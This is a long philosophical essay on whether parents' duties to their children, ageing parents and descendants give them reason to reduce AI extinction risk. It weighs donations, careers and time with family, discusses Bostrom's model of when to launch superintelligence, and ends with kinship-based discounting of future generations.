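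The gift would save eight lives in expectation, but the same money spent on antimalarial bednets would save 25, at $4,000 a life. Greaves and MacAskill offer their figure for AI spending as a lower bound, and the gift would save more lives than the nets if AI spending were a little over three times as effective as that. Otherwise, a donor who cares equally about everyone alive should buy nets, unless she also counts people who haven't been born.

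Even if a mother values each of her two children a million times as much as a stranger, they make up only 0.025% of the weighted benefit of reducing AI risk for eight billion people. For her children to account for half of it, she would have to value each of them as much as four billion strangers. If she says that she gives to AI safety for her family's sake, but defends the size of the gift by citing expected lives saved, her defence rests almost entirely on impartial aggregation.

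The same goes for the citizen who gives out of loyalty to Americans. The 0.34 of a life is a sum of 340 million tiny benefits. Her loyalty determines whose benefits she counts, but she still has to add them up. Philosophers who deny that tiny benefits to many people can combine into a strong claim on anybody would have to reject the American figure along with the global one.

### Doing one's part

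The most promising reply is that parents should consider what they can do together. Suppose ten million parents each reduce the chance of AI killing everyone by one in a billion, and the effects add up. The chance then falls by one percentage point, which protects each child more than a thousand years in car seats would. This figure combines the efforts of many parents but counts the benefit to only one child. Even a mother with no interest in strangers can therefore see that the joint effort is worth a great deal to her own son. That gives her a strong reason to want it to happen, and to support a law or tax that makes everyone contribute.

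She has much less reason to contribute if nobody makes her. Her son gets almost the whole percentage point if the other 9,999,999 parents take part, whether or not she joins them, and if they don't, her joining gets him only one in a billion. Cripps's view that each parent owes it to her own child to do her part is convincing for the stranded fathers, since their plan needs every one of them. With ten million parents, the mother who went to the meeting seems to be the one with a complaint against the mother who stayed at home, who has been unfair to her. But the duty to be fair to other contributors, most of them strangers, is a general one that applies equally to people without children.

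Parents could make reducing AI risk a special obligation again by promising each other to work on it. If twenty families at a school agree to take turns lobbying their representative, each owes the other nineteen its turn, however little the lobbying achieves. This works only among people who have promised, and it doesn't show that anyone had to promise.

Greaves and MacAskill would explain the duty differently. They describe a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, and people deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or reduce their carbon footprint. Each can do at most a tiny amount for any other particular person, yet at least some of them clearly have to act. They think the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake in total. The wartime example appeals to partialists because the soldier may well say that he is fighting for his family. But if Greaves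 and MacAskill are right, his duty comes from adding up what victory means to everyone, and his family is a very small part of that.

A commenter on *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* gives a reason to vote that doesn't depend on totals. Democracy works properly only if most people vote, so everyone who votes helps to maintain it, even if no single vote changes the result. This seems right about elections, which are an established practice that most people help to keep going. Parents have no comparable practice for controlling AI. The argument therefore gives a parent a reason to vote, and perhaps to think about AI when she does, but little reason to start a campaign that nobody may join.

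Greaves and MacAskill also concede in a footnote that nobody in their examples is giving up a chance to save many identified people. Parents sometimes face a smaller version of that choice. A father whose daughter needs an expensive operation couldn't justify to her spending the money on doing his part to reduce AI risk.

### Letters to politicians

Some of what a parent could do takes so little time that it hardly matters whether it works. If a letter to a member of Congress takes twenty minutes and lowers the risk by one in a trillion, which is a pure guess, it saves 0.00034 of an American life on average, or one life for every 3,000 letters. At that rate, a citizen who cares about compatriots could save a life with about 1,000 hours of writing, and very few volunteers achieve as much.

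The letter does almost nothing for the mother's own child. She would do more for him by spending those twenty minutes testing the smoke alarms. She can't complain that the letter is too much to ask, since it takes so little time, but she still needs a reason to write it, and that reason has to come from concern for a large number of other people.

### People with unusual influence

*Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* is more optimistic about ordinary people's influence. It points out that you are at most about four steps away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, and can influence someone who influences someone who influences them. But nearly everybody is about four steps away, and they can't all have more influence than average.

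Some people can change the odds much more than average because their work bears directly on AI. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. It estimates that one additional career in AI safety averts 49 microdooms, using a model that it describes as extremely naive and that starts from a risk above 20%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the chance that the researcher's own child dies in it falls by about one in 20,000. That is about as much protection as seven years of car seats, and most parents would take it seriously.

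Other estimates are far lower. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was choosing a career concluded that a new graduate in safety research does as much good as someone who gives $5.1 million a year to highly effective charities. The student got this figure by multiplying a small reduction in risk by about 90 billion people, over nine tenths of whom don't exist yet. Those figures imply a reduction of about 4 in 100 million, so the career protects the graduate's own child as much as riding in a car seat for two days.

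The student later posted a correction because the calculation had used a 0.75% chance of catastrophe and credited it to a forecasting group whose estimate was 25%. At 25%, the career would reduce risk about as much as using a car seat for two months. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Commenters on both the voting post and the student's post warned that safety work can increase the danger, for instance by making AI easier to sell, which speeds up its development. Separately, a commenter on Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) argued that the newest recruit adds less than the average member of the field, because if 1,000 people have some chance of averting disaster, 500 people probably have much more than half that chance.

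For a few people, protecting their own family is a strong reason to reduce AI risk, even without counting the benefit to strangers. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, a funder who spends $1 billion well reduces her own child's risk of death by one in 100,000, about as much as using a car seat for a year and a half. A legislator who casts the deciding vote for a law that cuts the risk by one percentage point makes her child safer by one in a hundred. The same may be true of an executive who can delay the release of a dangerous system. But an engineer at the same company probably makes no difference to her child's safety if someone equally good would have taken the job.

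### When love and duty favour different causes

Perhaps general duties give people their reason to reduce AI risk, and love for their children gets them to act on it, so family ties don't have to justify anything. Bengio fits this view quite well, because his own children led him to work on behalf of everyone's.

This is plausible as psychology, and there is nothing wrong with a doctor going into cancer research because her mother died of cancer. But an impartial justification gives no reason to act to a parent who doesn't accept impartial aggregation. The motive and the justification can also favour different causes. If Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound is close to the truth and only living people count, a father with a general duty to save lives should spend his $100,000 on bednets. His fear for his daughter makes him want to spend it on AI safety, although it would do more for her in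 her college fund. Love and impartial duty both favour AI safety only if he thinks the work is considerably more effective than the lower bound implies, or if he counts future generations, as longtermists do.

### Time with the children

A parent could put time as well as money into reducing AI risk. For a child with 70 years ahead of her, lowering the chance of an early death by one in a billion adds about two seconds to her life expectancy. If her father misses one bedtime story to achieve this, she loses more time with him than she gains in life expectancy.

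Even people who work on the problem full time may do little to change the odds for their own families. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a low case, in which a researcher saves 830 years of life over 20 years of work, and a median case of about 5 million years of life saved over 5 years. Divided equally among 8.3 billion people, the low case gives each person about three seconds and the median case about five hours. In the median case, a researcher's daughter who loses five years of evenings with her father gains only five hours of expected life, so she is worse off even though humanity as a whole benefits enormously.

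The closer a catastrophe is, the more work conflicts with family, because each summer is a larger share of the time a father may have left with his daughter, and he usually can't do much to extend that time. Believing the warnings about AI can therefore give an ordinary parent a reason to work less and spend more time at home.

Julia Wise, a mother of three, reached something like this conclusion in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024). She writes that she is trying to be more like the grasshopper and less like the ant, after the fable in which the ant stores food for the winter while the grasshopper enjoys the summer. In practice that means more hugs and more travel, even when the children miss school for it, though they do still go to school. Wise thinks she may be wrong about AI or its timing, and points out that in 1750 it would have been premature to stop teaching a child shoemaking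 just because factories were coming. Wallace (2025), in *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child*, credited her essay with putting a new kind of parenting anxiety into words.

Wise also considers the decision whether to have children when one's work might affect how AI turns out. She finds it reasonable either to make major personal decisions as one likes, even if the work suffers, or to care more about the work going well than about a fulfilling personal life. She thinks it would be corrosive if the field came to see forgoing children as a sign of dedication, and suggests spending a lot on childcare as a compromise. With either attitude, family and AI work compete for the same hours. An argument from special obligations would have to claim that parents owe the work to their children, and Wise doesn't suggest that they do.

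Wise quotes C.S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was going to destroy everyone, people should be doing sensible things when it came, such as teaching and bathing the children. She finds this useful but says it undervalues trying hard to prevent the destruction. A commenter doubted whether survivors of the atomic bombings would agree with Lewis. Lewis's advice is good for people who can't do anything about the bomb, which in 1948 was nearly everyone, but it would have been bad for the people in charge of it.

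Philosophers who bring partiality into debates about the future also tend to treat it as competing with concern for future people. Mogensen (2021), in *Moral demands and the far future*, argues that utilitarianism seems to put improving the long-term future ahead even of helping people who are badly off now. If helping strangers in extreme poverty has to give way, so would reading bedtime stories to one's children. Jordan Walters replies to demands of this kind in the Blog of the APA's *Longtermism and its Limits* (2025), arguing that partiality toward those near and dear limits how much longtermists can ask, without showing that the future doesn't matter. He also includes duties to the dead. A typical American funeral costs between $7,000 and $12,000 and doesn't save anyone, but most people would still refuse a pill that stopped them grieving and left them free to care about future generations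 instead.

Most people would also think badly of a son who skipped his father's funeral so that he could donate the $10,000 he saved to AI safety. By the estimate used above, his gift would lower the risk by one in ten billion. People don't measure what they owe their families by the expected number of lives saved. That supports the father's choice to go home for the bedtime story, and it could in principle support a parent who feels bound to work on AI however small the effect. But attending the funeral honours the dead man whatever else happens, whereas a campaign that never had any prospect of making a child safer does little for the child.

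Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, is less confident that ties of kinship and friendship can limit the longtermist argument. They give us reason to care more about our own people, but strangers still matter considerably, and with enough of them their combined interests outweigh those ties. Riedener instead argues for a limit on the grounds that lives a million years from now will be so unlike ours that we can't genuinely appreciate what is good in them, and that our influence on them is so indirect that it adds little meaning to our own lives. Someone who made every decision for the sake of the far future would end up alienated from everything she cares about. Riedener's example is Kaya, a politician with a gift for improving schools in Eritrea, who may rightly stay with that work even if she could do somewhat more good elsewhere.

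A parent worried about AI is in a different position, because the child is alive now and the parent knows what is good about the child's life. But the worry about indirect influence still applies. A mother who drafts comments on a bill may never find out whether anyone read them, whereas she does the good herself and sees it happen when she reads to her daughter. Riedener thinks that saving enormous numbers of living people, if we could do it fairly directly, would outweigh almost anything else, and doesn't use the argument to excuse people from helping their contemporaries. Riedener also thinks the United States should spend more on AI safety.

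Greaves and MacAskill accept that people may always be permitted to save their own child's life, but they find it quite plausible that an emergency such as a war overrides the ordinary freedom to live with one's family. Millions of fathers left home in the Second World War, but states conscripted many of them, so each family that gave up a father was also protected by all the other fathers who served. Someone who leaves home to work on AI risk today mostly does so alone, and unless he is one of the few people with real influence, his children go without him and get little in return.

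Riedener suggests weighing commitments like these over a whole life rather than expecting the right balance every month. That would ordinarily help a safety researcher with a two-year-old, who could do the demanding work once her daughter was older. If the danger comes within ten years, though, she can't put off the work, and she won't get back the time she misses with her daughter at this age.

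## Children, ageing parents and the timing of superintelligence

Suppose a woman of 45 has a six-year-old son and an 80-year-old mother with heart disease. Her mother will probably live to receive a cure if AI leads to one within five years, but probably not if it takes fifteen. The woman's duty to her son gives her a reason to want AI companies to slow down until they can make their systems safe, while her duty to her mother gives her a reason to want them to hurry. Governments have other reasons for speed, such as fear of falling behind a rival, but the medical reason applies even to people whose loyalty extends only to their families.

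Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has predicted that AI will make cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "relics of the past" in less than a decade, and has said elsewhere that it might take five, ten or fifteen years. Torres (2026) quotes both predictions in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*, but opposes Amodei's whole project and regards the talk of cures as marketing. Some caution seems wise, since Amodei made a similar forecast in a video for investors before Anthropic's share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026). His earlier timeline also depended on powerful AI arriving first. But Amodei (2024) also wrote, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, that most people underestimate how bad the risks of AI could be, as well as how good AI could be.

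### When launching would lengthen lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to be built. He takes a person-affecting stance and leaves possible future generations for another paper. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than Russian roulette, the one many writers use. The operation may kill the patient, but the patient will certainly die without it. Similarly, 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence.

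His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let x be the chance that launching kills everyone at once. If it goes well, people can expect to live L1 more years, and without it they can expect L0. Launching therefore gives each person (1 − x) × L1 years on average, which is more than L0 whenever

x < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. For L1, he supposes medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Someone facing that risk every year would live about 1,400 more years on average. The condition then becomes x < 1 − 40/1,400, so launching raises life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone is below 97%.

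The 1,400 years are an assumption about what superintelligence could do. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports that Bostrom stresses there is no clinical evidence for them. He has also told critics that it would be misleading to say his model makes a 97% risk acceptable, because the model only calculates life expectancy and leaves out much else that matters.

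The average hides a large difference between the woman's son and her mother. Suppose that without superintelligence the son has 75 years left and the mother has 8. The table applies Bostrom's condition to each. The middle row uses a prediction that lifespans will double to about 150 years, which AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* attributes to Amodei's essay. All the figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

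| What success would bring | Highest risk worth taking for the boy | Highest risk worth taking for his grandmother |
|---|---|---|
| 20 extra years | 21% | 71% |
| Life to 150 | 48% | 89% |
| 1,400 years | 95% | 99% |

If success adds 1,400 years, the boy and his grandmother have nearly the same interests, because each risks little compared with what they might gain. If it adds 20, the boy risks losing 75 years to gain 20, while his grandmother risks only 8. Geoffrey Irving estimates the risk at about 50%, a figure he also gives in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). At that level, launching now would raise the grandmother's life expectancy in every row of the table, but the boy's only in the last. At 10%, it would raise both in every row.

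The medical argument can justify a large risk to a child only if superintelligence would extend the child's life enormously. Curing heart disease and cancer wouldn't be nearly enough, since most children already reach old age.

### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p0 and falls at a continuous rate r. Ordinary deaths occur at a yearly rate m0 before launch (1/40) and m1 after a successful one (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the most years of life is then

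t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

or no wait at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. In plain terms, the world should keep waiting for as long as another year's safety work saves more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths costs. If the risk starts at 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best wait | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|
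| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best wait in the model is short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, and also when it barely improves, because waiting achieves little. Alarmingly, the last column shows that if researchers remove 5% of the remaining danger each year, the model's best launch date still carries an almost one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

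The boy and his grandmother also disagree about timing. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then by the same formula the grandmother should want an immediate launch and the boy should want to wait almost 15 years, by which time she has an 84% chance of having died. The formula understates how long he can wait, because it assumes his risk of death is the same every year, whereas a healthy six-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next two decades.

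One of the complications Bostrom adds is discounting, which gives less weight to years of life the further off they are. At his medium rate of 3% a year, the 97% in the simple condition falls to about 44%. The boy's threshold falls from 95% to 29% and his grandmother's from 99% to 80%. Centuries of extra life then count for little, so waiting longer is usually better in the model. But if life after a successful launch would be far better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the good years to start soon.

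People are also risk-averse. Few would accept a coin flip between dying now and living twice as long as they otherwise would. Bostrom borrows a measure of this reluctance from health economics and finds that it lengthens the best waiting times but doesn't change the overall results much. Applied to the simple choice between 40 years and 1,400, without discounting, it lowers the 97% only to about 93%. But someone with that level of risk aversion would still accept a coin flip between dying now and living 2.6 times as long. For the boy, that means an even chance of dying today and an even chance of living to about 200. It is hard to imagine his mother agreeing to this, so the measure probably understates how careful parents are with their children's lives.

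The economist Charles Jones reached a related result in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises the paper, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should tolerate a much larger total risk. A family with a comfortable house gains little from a second one, so greater wealth is a poor reason to risk their lives. Longer lives are a better reason, because the possible gain, like the possible loss, is in years of life. This result helps explain why advocates of speed talk to families more about Alzheimer's than about economic growth.

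Bostrom's more elaborate models favour moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing just before full deployment, a strategy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest during that pause, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. The best pause is often a few months or a few years long.

He also says that no policy follows from the models alone. Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and trying to change the date could backfire. For example, a pause might push development into secret military programmes, or become permanent when its supporters meant it to be brief. So a parent who accepts every number in the paper still has to decide whether a particular law would work.

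### A year's delay for a family of six

Choosing between slightly different launch dates for superintelligence is more realistic than choosing between launching now and never. Consider a family of two children, two parents and two grandparents, in which each grandparent has an 8% chance of dying in any given year. For simplicity, suppose that nobody else in the family would die during a year's delay, and that a successful launch would save everyone still alive.

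If launching today carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, the expected number of surviving family members is 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. If the launch is delayed by a year, an average of 4 + 2 × 0.92 = 5.84 members would still be alive when it happened. The expected number of survivors would again be 5.4 if the risk had fallen to 1 − 5.4/5.84, or about 7.5%. The delay is therefore worthwhile for the family if a year of safety work removes more than about a quarter of the risk.

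The family's members would disagree on that figure if they thought only of themselves. Any reduction in risk would justify the year for the children, but for each grandparent the risk would have to fall from 10% to about 2%.

The starting risk also matters. If it is below about 2.7%, the family shouldn't wait even if a year's work would eliminate it, because the grandparents are more likely to die in that year than in the launch. If it is 50%, the delay only has to reduce it to 48.6%, because grandparents with an even chance of surviving the launch lose less by waiting.

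These calculations favour speed too much, because superintelligence would not cure everyone on the day it launched. Researchers would have to find treatments, test them and manufacture enough for everybody. An 80-year-old with an 8% yearly risk of death has only a 43% chance of living another ten years. If cures arrived ten years after launch, a year's delay would harm the grandparents less, and the risk would need to fall only from 10% to about 8.7% to justify it. The case for hurrying for an ageing parent's sake therefore depends on medicine improving very soon after superintelligence arrives.

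### Do the duties cancel out?

Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should usually want an earlier launch of superintelligence than the young and healthy if they think only of themselves. Concern for relatives can change these preferences. A grandfather may prefer to wait for his grandchildren's sake, while a young woman may want to hurry for her father's. Bostrom suggests that concern for kin may come out "roughly a wash" because people love their parents as well as their children, so including it would leave the best date for the whole population about the same.

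That may be right about the population as a whole, but people have duties to their own particular families. A father whose parents are dead has no reason to hurry superintelligence for anyone but himself, while a childless woman who looks after her mother has reason to hurry it for her mother's sake.

The interests of a child and a parent may not cancel out, even for someone who loves them equally. Suppose success brings 20 extra years and the woman cares equally about every year of her son's life and her mother's. At Irving's 50% risk, launching now gives her mother 6 more years on average and her son 27.5 fewer. She should accept the gamble only if the risk is below about 33%, much nearer her son's limit than her mother's. If success brings 1,400 extra years, she should accept almost any risk, for the same reason that each of them should.

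She may also owe them different things. On the accounts of parental duty described earlier, she has to protect her son because she brought him into the world or committed herself to raising him, and neither is true of her mother. Her duties to her mother more plausibly come from gratitude or from the relationship itself, and they usually consist of visits, money and care. If her mother could be cured only by a procedure that gave the boy a 10% chance of dying, it would plainly be wrong for her to agree to it. Launching superintelligence is importantly different because the boy could benefit from it too. But then the main argument for taking the risk is what he stands to gain, and his grandmother's illness adds fairly little.

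The grandmother can also give up her claim, which the boy is too young to do. Many grandparents would tell their daughter not to endanger a six-year-old for their sake, and Bostrom notes that an old person with a beloved grandchild may want a slower timetable.

On the other hand, the grandmother is already ill, and an AI catastrophe may never happen. Bostrom also describes a prioritarian argument for speed, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. If having few years left makes someone worse off, this favours the old. The usual reply is that the grandmother has had 80 years and the boy only six. Bostrom considers the view that about 70 years is a full life, after which more years add little, and admits that it would justify waiting much longer. He rejects it because old age seems unattractive mainly when it brings pain and loneliness. In one study he cites, more than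 two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. But someone can think an 80-year-old's life is precious and still think it worse for a child to die at six.

Most families would also see a difference between losing one member and losing everyone, which the sum for the family of six leaves out by counting a 10% chance that all of them die as 0.6 of an ordinary death. When a grandmother dies of heart failure, her daughter is bereaved, but her grandson grows up remembering her, and much of what she cared about continues. If a catastrophe kills them all, nothing of the family is left. Someone who thinks relationships are valuable for their own sake, or who has made her family the main project of her life, has reason to give extra weight to that outcome. On the other hand, a successful launch could keep the whole family together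 for centuries, and Bostrom counts the company of friends and relatives among the things that would make a very long life worth living. How much this compensates depends on whether people would mind losing the family they have more than they would like keeping it for longer, and most people probably would.

### Who may take the risk

A heart patient decides for herself whether to have an operation. A grandmother can likewise accept a risk to her own life, but superintelligence can't be launched for her alone, so her grandson would face the same risk.

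Parents consent to dangerous surgery when their child needs it, but they don't have the authority to approve an operation for a healthy six-year-old that has a 10% chance of killing him and might help him live past 80. Bostrom could reply that the boy isn't really healthy, since ageing will eventually kill him. But it won't kill him soon, and if everyone waited twelve years, he could decide for himself as an adult at almost no extra risk to himself. His grandmother, however, would have a 63% chance of dying during those twelve years. The boy's mother therefore has a duty as his guardian to keep his options open, which conflicts with her hope of saving her own mother.

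The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom with shaping his own thinking about AI, also focuses on consent in his criticism, *Full speed ahead!* He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody launches superintelligence. He doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, because that would amount to a ban. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. The boy would still have no say in a majority vote unless somebody voted on his behalf.

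Häggström also objects that the paper mostly measures well-being and pays little attention to what people actually want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He adds that the passage on relatives covers only those alive today, whereas he cares about future generations too. His most serious charge is that Bostrom makes a bold case for speed but can retreat, if challenged, to saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström fears that policymakers will remember the bold case and forget the qualifications.

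Bostrom answered much the same objections from other critics in an online discussion. He said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more complicated correct view and is worth studying separately. He agreed that parents' wishes for their children favour waiting, and repeated that people's wishes for their parents favour hurrying. He also agreed that the patient should have the final say about the operation, but pointed out that someone can work out the odds without settling who ought to decide. He thought it quite plausible that people would quote the paper carelessly.

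These answers are reasonable for a philosopher exploring an argument, since nobody can examine every moral consideration at once. They are less helpful to someone who wants to act on the paper. A parent can't leave out her wish for her son to grow up in order to simplify her decision, because it is one of the main things she has to consider.

Most of the conflict between the boy and his grandmother would disappear if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough, expected within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90%. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, and fewer people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait today. The woman with a sick mother and a young son can support research into heart disease, or into narrower AI tools for medicine, without choosing between her mother and her son. If her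 mother dies before the research succeeds, her son will still benefit from it.

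## Loyalty to communities, descendants and humanity

The calculations about the boy and his grandmother left out future people. The boy may have children one day, and his mother may already care about them, or about the future of her town or of humanity. If these loyalties extend far enough into the future, she could regard human extinction as much worse than eight billion deaths, even if she doesn't count every possible future life equally, as longtermists usually do.

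Obligations to descendants are a problematic reason to prevent extinction, because a special obligation has to be owed to somebody. If AI kills everyone in 2035, a young boy's children will never exist, so his mother won't have let them down. Duties to future people give her a good reason not to leave them a terrible world, but it is much less clear that those duties give her a reason to prevent an event that would stop those people from being born.

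### Descendants who may never exist

Cripps also argues, more tentatively than she does about living children, that people who have children owe something directly to their later descendants. For this she has to assume the causal account of parents' duties, which leaves out adoptive parents. She also has to assume that never having a biological child would be a serious loss for very many people.

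By having a daughter, a couple make possible a line of descendants who can go hungry or fall ill. If causing their daughter to exist makes them responsible for protecting her, it may make them responsible for protecting those descendants too. One objection is that their daughter will decide whether to have a child, and one person's free choice usually ends another's responsibility. Cripps replies with an example in which Anna pushes a boulder down a hill, and it will crush Jane's leg unless Jane diverts it onto Sara. If Jane diverts it, Anna is still partly to blame for Sara's injuries, because Jane could have prevented them only by making a great sacrifice. Cripps argues that many daughters would likewise find it a great sacrifice not to have children, so their parents share responsibility for the grandchildren. The comparison is a stretch, since plenty of people decide against having children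 and don't feel a loss as serious as a crushed leg.

Cripps thinks the duty eventually ends, though she expects it to last for at least several generations. Parents have it only toward people whose existence was a reasonably foreseeable result of something the parents could have avoided. In her simplified example, every family has at most one child, and each child has an 80% chance of becoming a parent. A couple's chance of having a grandchild is then 80%, a great-grandchild 64% and a great-great-grandchild 51%. By the eleventh step it is below 9%. The duty ends when a descendant is less likely than a pregnancy would be for a couple who use contraception scrupulously.

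The duty wouldn't fade for this reason in larger families. If people have two children each on average, enough to replace the population, anyone whose line survives the first few generations will probably have hundreds of descendants three centuries later. But each of those descendants will have up to 1,024 ancestors alive today. It is hard to see what any one of those ancestors owes her in particular, and the duty then looks much like one that everyone owes to everyone.

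Cripps writes about climate change, which will harm people who do exist. Her argument extends fairly easily to an AI catastrophe that leaves survivors, for example if humanity permanently loses control and the boy's grandchildren grow up with no say in how they live. It also applies to an extinction that comes late enough to kill those grandchildren. But if everyone dies while the boy is still at school, the argument adds nothing to what his mother already owed him.

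### A chain from parents to children

Parents care about their children, who will probably care about theirs, and several writers have tried to extend concern to the distant future by linking these attachments. In *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974), the philosopher John Passmore described a chain of love between generations. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined the people who choose principles of justice as heads of families who care about their immediate descendants. The economist Richard Howarth (1992) linked generations through obligations instead of feelings, arguing that parents must leave their children able to meet their own obligations, which include doing the same for the grandchildren, and so on. Cripps notes that such theories use people's stake in the next generation to support a general duty to protect it, not a special one.

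It matters whether the links are feelings or obligations. Suppose engineers build a system this decade that will run harmlessly for 150 years and then kill everyone, and only people alive now could fix it. On the version based on love, a mother today has no reason to act, because the children and grandchildren she loves will be dead by then. The parents alive when it happens will care a great deal, but they won't be able to help. On Howarth's version, she has a reason to act. The last parents will owe their children protection that they can't provide, so their own parents shouldn't have left them in that position, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to hers.

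Neither version explains what is wrong with the chain ending, because if everyone died at once or nobody had more children, no later generation would be left with duties it couldn't meet. The later links matter mainly for AI risks that develop slowly. For example, people might hand over decisions to AI systems in a way that suits everyone for two generations but that their great-grandchildren can't reverse.

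### Discounting for kinship

Someone might accept that future people count but give them less weight the more distant they are. Economists already do something like this when they decide how much a society should spend on its future. They use a discount rate, which is the lowest return that makes a project worth its cost today. Frank Ramsey's formula for it, from 1928, is

r = δ + ηg.

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how much less an extra dollar matters as people get richer, and δ is pure time preference, the rate at which well-being itself counts for less because it comes later. The economist William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% a year, while Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1%, and only to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive. This difference accounts for much of their disagreement about how fast to cut emissions.

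Most moral philosophers side with Stern, on the grounds that a person's date of birth doesn't make her needs any less pressing. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, thinks they have overlooked partiality. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that other people have a lower moral status. In the same way, people could care less about later generations because their ties to them are weaker, without thinking that those generations matter less in themselves. He calls this discounting for kinship. The argument runs:

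1. People may strongly favour their own children, and to some extent they must.
2. They may also favour their grandchildren, but less, and their great-grandchildren less again.
3. The later a descendant lives, the more distant a relative she usually is.
4. So people may give each generation less weight than the one before.

Childless people can substitute nieces and nephews. Kinship here means whatever about family relationships justifies partiality, whether or not that involves genes.

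Derek Parfit had dismissed the idea in under a page of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He said special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harms, so kinship couldn't justify discounting those harms. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. It may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but you would have much stronger reasons not to if the one were your own child. Mogensen also points out that major policies change who gets born. A few centuries from now, nobody alive may be someone who would have been better off if we had chosen differently, and on some accounts that means we haven't harmed anyone.

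Parfit also argued that we owe something even to strangers, and that our descendants can't count for less than strangers do. A constant discount rate such as 1.5% would eventually give them less weight than strangers, so a discount based on kinship has to level off. Mogensen agrees, but doesn't see this as an objection to discounting for kinship. Economists like constant rates because a planner who uses any other kind may make plans she can predict she will later want to abandon. Mogensen replies that after a few generations different people will be making the plans, with different children to care about, so no one is being inconsistent if the earlier plans are abandoned.

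Mogensen is more troubled by some limits he raises himself. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, a person living 500 years from now has 1/1,710 of the weight of a person alive today. To justify this by kinship, you would have to value one of your own people more than 1,710 living strangers, which strikes Mogensen as excessive clan loyalty. Kinship also gives nobody a reason to discount other people's descendants. A Dane with no relatives in Bangladesh has no closer tie to a Bangladeshi alive now than to one born in 2200. And because everyone has different relatives, a government can't derive a single discount rate from kinship.

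Mogensen thinks most of this stops being a problem when the whole world has to decide together. Suppose Hiroko's son Kasei and Nadezhda's daughter Nikki are drowning, along with Zoya, whom neither mother knows. The two women can save exactly two people, and only by working together. Neither has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to Zoya, but together they have most reason to save Kasei and Nikki. Similarly, everyone alive today may together have reason to favour the next generation, who are their children, over later ones. From this collective point of view no future person is a stranger, and it makes sense to use one rate for everybody. Mogensen is mainly concerned with climate policy, but he says this approach would also suit risks from artificial intelligence.

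The worry about clan loyalty remains even though humanity as a whole has no living strangers, because it could have had some. If we discovered human beings on another planet, they would count for something, and our remote descendants shouldn't count for less than those strangers would. Mogensen therefore finds it plausible that the weight of a future person should never fall below 1/500.

### How much the discount changes

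Mogensen doesn't say exactly how fast concern should decline. For illustration, suppose that it halves with every generation of 30 years, as genetic relatedness does. Ziegler and Tunney (2012), in *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are*, used relatedness as a measure of closeness in an experiment about money, with 0.5 for a parent or sibling, 0.25 for a niece or nephew and 0.125 for a cousin. If strangers have a weight of 1/500, a descendant living t years from now has a weight of

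1/500 + (499/500) × (1/2)^(t/30).

The table shows how many future people it would take to match one person alive today.

| Years from now | Kinship discount | Constant 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 300 | 336 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2.9 million |

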